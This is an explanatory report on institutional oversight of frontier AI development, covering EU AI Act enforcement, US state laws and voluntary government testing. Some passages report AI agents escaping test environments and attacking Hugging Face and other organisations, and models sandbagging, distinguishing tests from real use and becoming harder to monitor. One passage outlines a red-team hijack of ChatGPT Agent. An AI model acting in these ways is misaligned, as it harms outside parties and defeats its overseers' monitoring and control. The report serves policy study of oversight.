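# Human oversight of AI development through partnerships between institutions: models, examples and limits

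## What does it mean for people to oversee AI development, and who does it?

Overseeing AI development means checking how companies build, test, use and release AI models, and getting them to change course when the checks find a problem. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the developers that train them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Overseers may be a developer's own staff or directors, or they may work for regulators, government testing institutes, standards bodies, independent evaluators or universities. They rarely work alone, because each institution lacks something that another has.

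European law uses "human oversight" in a narrower sense. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people by their faces at a distance. Companies must design these systems so that a person can monitor them in use, disregard their output, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. The duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A bank clerk who overrules a credit-scoring program exercises oversight in this sense, but has no say in how a developer trained the underlying model. This report is about oversight of that earlier stage.

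In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) use the term "external scrutiny" to mean that people whom the developer does not employ help produce and circulate assessments of its models' risks. They want outsiders involved because a developer may misstate what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, or may fail to find a flaw, since nobody fully understands the inner workings of these models and the range of possible uses is vast. Oversight of development is broader than external scrutiny because it also includes the developer's own checks and the power to act on what anyone finds.

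### From training run to release

A developer makes a model by running data through large computing clusters and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks and kinds of behaviour, which is known as post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training. An outsider who judged a model only by the size of its first training run could badly underestimate it.

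Outsiders can already evaluate models at this stage. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing harm. Evaluators can test smaller, similar models to forecast what the large one will do, inspect the training data, and repeat their tests during training. Anderljung and colleagues want the results to influence whether the developer trains the model at all and how heavily it guards the weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives a reason to start this early. Even if a company withdraws a model from the public, someone may steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

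Internal deployment usually comes next. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. By then the system is doing real work, often with fewer restrictions than the public version will have. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may let it change experimental code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's internal code. Internal deployment also affects people outside the company, because a model that speeds up research helps to determine what the company releases next, and when.

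Outsiders see least when a company uses a model internally, because they don't have the user complaints, press coverage and rivals' tests that follow a public release. An overseer would need the company's monitoring records, its code, or conversations with its staff to learn what is happening. To intervene, it would also need a say before internal use begins. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before they let staff use a model widely. The stakes have grown since *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first and might never release some of them.

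Most outside testing has so far come later, just before release. This pre-deployment testing often includes red-teaming, in which people try to make a model or its safeguards fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside groups tested early versions of GPT-5. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested it with and without its safeguards, and several groups could read its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. This reasoning can show that a model is deliberately underperforming. Testing at this stage can still change the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this testing has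 become harder to do reliably, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

AI models still need oversight after release. Users find abilities that nobody tested for, and the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it, so an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

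### Six kinds of institution

Regulators make or enforce binding rules. In the EU, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In the United States, the states do much of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company lost control of its models in 80 incidents.

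Government AI institutes are public bodies that test frontier models, mostly by agreement with the developers. The two mentioned most often below are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Standards bodies bring companies, experts and officials together to write technical procedures. Under EU law, if a company follows a "harmonised standard", its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements.

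Oversight starts with the developers themselves, who run most of the tests, write risk reports in which they argue how risky their models are and why, and decide whether to release them. External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that assess its models or safety practices. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them, and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Universities develop test methods, train the people who use them and study the oversight system as a whole, usually without a product to sell.

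The first argument for partnership is that developers have information that regulators often don't know to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel developers to disclose. Their example is a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 that would let officials request code, data and weights. Officials would first have to know which company to investigate, and they would have no sign of a model that a company uses only internally.

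Governments need expertise as well as legal power. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to audit frontier developers, or keep up with the industry's pace. They also think a purely private system would be inadequate, because someone has to set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones. Their model is financial auditing, where private firms examine companies' accounts and public authorities write the rules. They acknowledge that this model has defects. Enron's auditors missed the fraud, and auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income have an incentive to be lenient.

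Shared work can also make each party's results more useful to the others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological evaluations. Its authors came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford, the research centre GovAI and elsewhere. Readers outside these organisations can use the standard to judge a developer's published results.

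Partnerships make evaluators dependent on the companies whose models they assess. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to see a model has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company pays the evaluator nothing. METR takes no payment for its model assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts access and free use of the models. It has also assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, because anyone can download the weights, but the weights don't show how the companies behave.

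### Six elements of oversight

An arrangement can be strong in one respect and useless in another, so it helps to take them apart.

| Element | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Authority | A right to demand information or a change |
| Access | A view of the models, records and staff that bear on the question |
| Expertise | The skill to test a model, and to notice when a test has gone wrong |
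| Independence | Freedom from the developer's control over who examines what, and from its money |
| Disclosure | The right to tell the public or a regulator what the examination found |
| Consequences | A cost to the developer if it ignores a serious finding |

Other lists overlap with this one. Anderljung and colleagues also name access, independence and expertise, and add resources, a searching attitude, and scrutiny in proportion to the risk. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has four conditions for its outside evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These don't include authority or consequences, perhaps as one should expect when a developer sets the terms for evaluators it has invited.

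The government institutes have expertise but lack authority. In July 2025, a CAISI team worked on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two security holes and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the agreements behind this work as voluntary, so an institute cannot insist on seeing the next product.

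Access was the most common gap in oversight at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could only send questions to a finished model and read the answers, as an ordinary user can. An evaluator with only this access cannot see how the company trained the model or whether it withheld a bad test result.

Outsiders may lack the expertise to test a model even when the company is willing to let them. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI wanted to know what an attacker could do by retraining them for biological or cyber attacks. It judged that few groups outside the major developers had the infrastructure and technical skill to run such experiments. So it ran them itself, asked outsiders to review its methods and results, and changed the procedure in response to their comments. The review was useful, but the reviewers still relied on OpenAI's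 experiments.

OpenAI's programme of November 2026, under which four outside organisations assess its models and safety work, is the test case for independence. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessing team and can choose which staff they speak to. The company answered, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors may ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. Both points may be true, but a company that approves whom its assessors interview still has some influence over the assessment.

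Disclosure fails when evaluators may not repeat what they learn. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing excerpts from its contracts in November 2025, because they show this problem. Evaluators had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it, and the confidential material included anything they had discovered by using an unreleased model. The terms of the agreement were also confidential. A milder restriction is redaction, which means removing confidential passages from a report before publishing it.

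President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that ignored its auditor's findings would break its promise but face no penalty under the accord.

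### From public promises to desks inside the company

The accord had a forerunner in the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced on 21 July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised security testing before release, in part by independent experts, and protection for unreleased weights. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) noted that they also promised to work with standards bodies. Fifteen companies had signed by that November. The testing promise covered products due for public release and did not mention models in use inside the companies.

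Governments then began to build their own testing capacity. Britain had set up a taskforce with £100 million, and both Britain and the United States founded institutes around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. (They have been called UK AISI and CAISI since 2025.) By April 2025, Stix and colleagues could also list bodies in Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan and France, and the EU's AI Office.

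The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a broader set of promises. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. They promised in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before and during training where appropriate. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They would also publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and share details too sensitive for the public with trusted bodies such as their home governments. On paper, these commitments extended oversight to training, but each company still set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

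In 2026, outside evaluators gained deeper access to AI developers. Early in the year, several developers gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the companies themselves and was not timed to a model release. In July and August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes this pilot. It was an early case of embedded evaluation, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems.

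Public pressure rose over the same summer, after OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Amodei called on the industry on 12 September to slow the pace at which its models advance, with embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access" that month. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and internal tools. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, OpenAI named its four assessors, including METR, and gave each one different terms.

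## What can regulators require AI developers to disclose or change?

Under the White House accord, a company that ignores its auditor breaks a promise but faces no penalty. Regulators have stronger powers. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, order the developer to withdraw it, and impose a fine. California's attorney general can ask a judge to change how a company tests its models. Both had started to use their powers by late 2026, but neither had obtained a fine or an order against a frontier developer in the cases described below.

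The European rules cover what the AI Act calls general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission's working test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The rules apply to developers that put such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

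Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required these developers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk.

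### From a question to a recall

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when these are not enough.

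The lightest formal power is to request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials may ask for the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and for anything else they need to check compliance. They must state their purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for the answer. Kwon and Casper described a circular problem in which officials don't know what to ask for. The Act partly solves this by requiring developers to write the documentation before anyone requests it, and to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

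If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk even if nobody suspects a breach, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then require access through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including the source code.

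The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and permission to inspect and alter the system's state while they use it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would show what they are doing, so that the developer cannot study their tests. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had far less access.

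The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work, and the developer has much less influence over them than OpenAI has over its invited assessors. The developer can send the Commission a reasoned objection to an expert, but the Commission decides. Before appointing anyone, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out, but it could count against many of the people with experience of testing frontier models, because they got that experience by working with developers.

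*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request measures from a developer, which can be fined for refusing. The Commission can tell the developer to meet its basic duties under Article 53. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the text doesn't mention a prior evaluation for this. Read literally, the article sets a stricter precondition for requesting better safeguards than for requesting a recall, although any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

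The implementing regulation allows the Commission to impose interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer up to the same maximum for breaking the underlying rules, ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

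These cases will be slow. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents cited against it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, and the period starts again whenever it requests information or access, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The public may learn little in the meantime, because the regulation generally forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains in these proceedings.

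### How a voluntary code fits binding duties

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025). Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

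Developers must meet the duties whether or not they sign the Code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show it another way. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

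Appendix 3.5 of the Code, its most important contribution to outside oversight, makes independent external evaluation the normal practice for these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) states that signatories must let evaluators read the model's chain of thought and test the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also have access to the model's activations (the internal signals it produces as it works) and logits (the scores it gives to each possible next piece of text). This access lets them look for dangerous knowledge that a model has but refuses to reveal. Evaluators themselves must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

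A signatory can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply, which depends partly on whether the two perform comparably on benchmarks, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This sensibly avoids repeating tests after a minor update, but models with similar scores can still behave differently when they act as agents. The second is when the developer has made reasonable efforts but cannot find a qualified evaluator. This exemption is harder to dismiss as a loophole because few organisations can do the work, but it gives developers little reason to help increase that number. In both cases, the developer first argues that it qualifies, and the AI Office then has to check.

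### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU and saw the process first-hand. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the Office supervises, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request. Under Article 91, which governs models, the developer has no such option and "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

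The requests came in two sets. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. Her figures roughly match those of a Commission spokesman, who told the news service MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq, however, reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

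The safety questions covered protection against theft of a model, by people or by other AI systems, and monitoring of its use after release. They also covered what access developers gave to external evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The question about recommendations is useful because an evaluator under contract may be unable to tell the public that a company ignored its advice, but the company now has to tell a regulator and can be fined for a misleading answer. Along with the questions, the Commission sent guidance on how to conduct external evaluations.

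In October the Commission sent more questions, this time to OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

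The European Commission's spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, although some outlets reported that a formal investigation had already begun, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, puts the likely start of formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027.

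Any such case will depend on whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, and Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official answered that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. Under that reading, the Commission could pursue the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not act on careless testing until a model escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the courts accept that argument, the Act would cover much more of the development process.

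### Who handles a complaint

The AI Office enforces the Act only for general-purpose models, AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. A Spanish regulator could therefore act against a local company's hiring software, but the AI Office would supervise the training of the model behind it.

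Member states were due to name their authorities by August 2025. When enforcement began a year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still warned that enforcement would depend on states designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources. National delays weaken the rules on AI products more than the oversight of frontier developers, which does not depend on these authorities.

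The AI Office has also opened three channels for outside information. One is a complaint tool that anyone can use to report the provider of an AI system the Office supervises. Another is for companies that build products on someone else's model and believe its developer has broken the Act. These companies have a legal right to complain and often a commercial reason, for example if a developer withholds documentation they need.

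The whistleblower tool is for people who work with a developer. It is probably most useful for overseeing development, because customers and the public cannot see a skipped test or an ignored warning. The Office promises to treat reports confidentially. Officials could use a good report to decide which document to request, though it would not prove a breach by itself.

### What California and New York require

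The United States has no federal equivalent of these powers, but two states have passed their own laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
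| Main targets | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers of frontier models, with a similar revenue threshold |
| Publication | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |
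| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety risks and requires an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No section of its own |

Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. A developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and California can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its framework. But the developer writes the framework and chooses its thresholds. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. California does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments.

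One requirement in SB 53 applies before a model is released. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and the office cannot stop the use they describe, but it does learn what developers have concluded about models the public hasn't seen.

The European and Californian rules overlap enough that a company can use much the same document to comply with both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU's Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. New York moved closer to California during negotiations over its bill. The legislature passed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul had them reduced.

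Federal politicians have tried to override state laws of this kind. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the ban, which failed that July, as noted in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so companies must follow these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

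### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The claims his office announced rest on general law. The office alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by putting the public at risk, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. It says OpenAI gave deceptive assurances that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the attorney general says that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted more than two days, while OpenAI ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. No court has tested these claims.

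California Attorney General Rob Bonta already had unusual leverage over OpenAI. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement did not prevent the hack. Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena that month. By the state's account, OpenAI replied with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, the subpoena gave the state little it could not already have read, and it had to go to court for more.

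California wants a judge to order monitoring systems and secure test environments. It is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the state's other demands are a greater threat to the company. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question.

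OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests, which supports part of this defence. But each company may still have been able to prevent the problem, and Bonta argues that this attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment.

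The suit targets the testing of unreleased models, which the Commission official said falls outside the AI Act. A judge could order changes to that testing without waiting for another escape. But California had to wait for a victim first, and a judge who may know little about AI agents would have to decide what a secure test environment is.

### Cost, speed and trade pressure

Companies objected to the European rules before they took effect. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on a draft of the Code filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that reports every six months would take safety engineers away from research to produce redundant paperwork. It also said that giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access, computing budgets and engineering support went far beyond existing norms. The first complaint has some force, because the same specialists often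 do the safety work and write it up. The second is weaker, because the companies had largely set the existing norms, which gave evaluators little access.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, twelve days before the Commission could issue fines. The Commission asked about the incidents in October, got its answers in late November, and may not open a formal case until January. Developers release new models in less time than that. Interim measures could shorten the delay, but the AI Office's AI safety team had only 38 people in July. For most problems, the informal dialogues may work faster than formal powers, provided that companies believe the Commission will use them if they don't cooperate.

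In the spring of 2026, developers chose when to offer the EU access to their new AI models, and which EU body to offer it to. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. Since August, a developer that refuses access risks a fine. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, so that it need not rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asks for the same thing. Its signatories point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies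 themselves declare about matters such as computing power and test results.

Trade pressure could keep the Commission from using its powers. After it fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would invite a similar response. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That makes sense for safety, but it also carries the greatest risk of a trade dispute because most of those developers are American.

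Bonta sued OpenAI even though California also had economic reasons to hold back. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all venture capital in the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

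## How do government institutes test models under voluntary agreements?

A government AI institute can examine a model before its release and report flaws while the developer can still fix them, whereas California could sue OpenAI only after the company's agents had attacked someone. But the institute needs the developer's permission. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers.

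CAISI is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

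NIST did not list the changes in its announcement, but its stated purpose for the testing had shifted. In 2024, NIST said the testing was meant to advance safe and trustworthy AI and to suggest safety improvements to the companies. In 2026, it put national security first and also wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition". One test can serve both purposes, but an agency that mainly wants to compare American models with foreign ones may spend less time on flaws unrelated to security.

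### What a developer shares

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and do research with the developers. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that the developers had still not released and that outsiders would otherwise know little about.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need this version to measure what the model can do, and the version with full safeguards to measure how well those safeguards work.

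Specialists from other parts of the government can join these evaluations. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which would let officials compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or cyberattacks.

Companies want this help because they cannot get it elsewhere. In a policy paper, OpenAI argued that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, made much the same argument about both institutes in IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

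UK AISI similarly tests models before and after release. It had tested more than 30 between its founding in November 2023 and October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's, which counts evaluations rather than models. Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations.

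The British institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These findings are good evidence of the testers' skill.

Neither institute can make a developer act on the test findings. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement doesn't specify who can end an agreement, or with how much notice. Since no law requires the testing, a developer can presumably stop it by not sending the next model.

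### What the public learns

The public sees only part of the results. UK AISI publishes research and a report on trends in frontier AI, and according to a UK government factsheet, it also uses its findings in dealings with companies, national security partners and other countries. But the government won't say which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That policy may help to keep companies willing to cooperate, but it also means that the public may not notice when one stops.

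CAISI became less open in 2026. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported both changes in July.

The developers' own documents are therefore the main place to look for CAISI's findings. Transformer checked the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, two models that had raised security concerns. The reports listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI may have found more because it has almost six times the funding, or CAISI's findings may have been secret, or the companies may have left them out. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without CAISI's own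 reports.

### A flaw fixed in one business day

In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent under its voluntary agreement with OpenAI. It used early access to study how the system worked, then attacked the version OpenAI had released. The team found two flaws but at first believed that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Further work showed that an attacker could use them. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

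Quick tests can miss serious problems. A team that had stopped at CAISI's first conclusion would have reported none. The flaws were also in a product that people were already using, so early access did not lead to a fix before release in this case.

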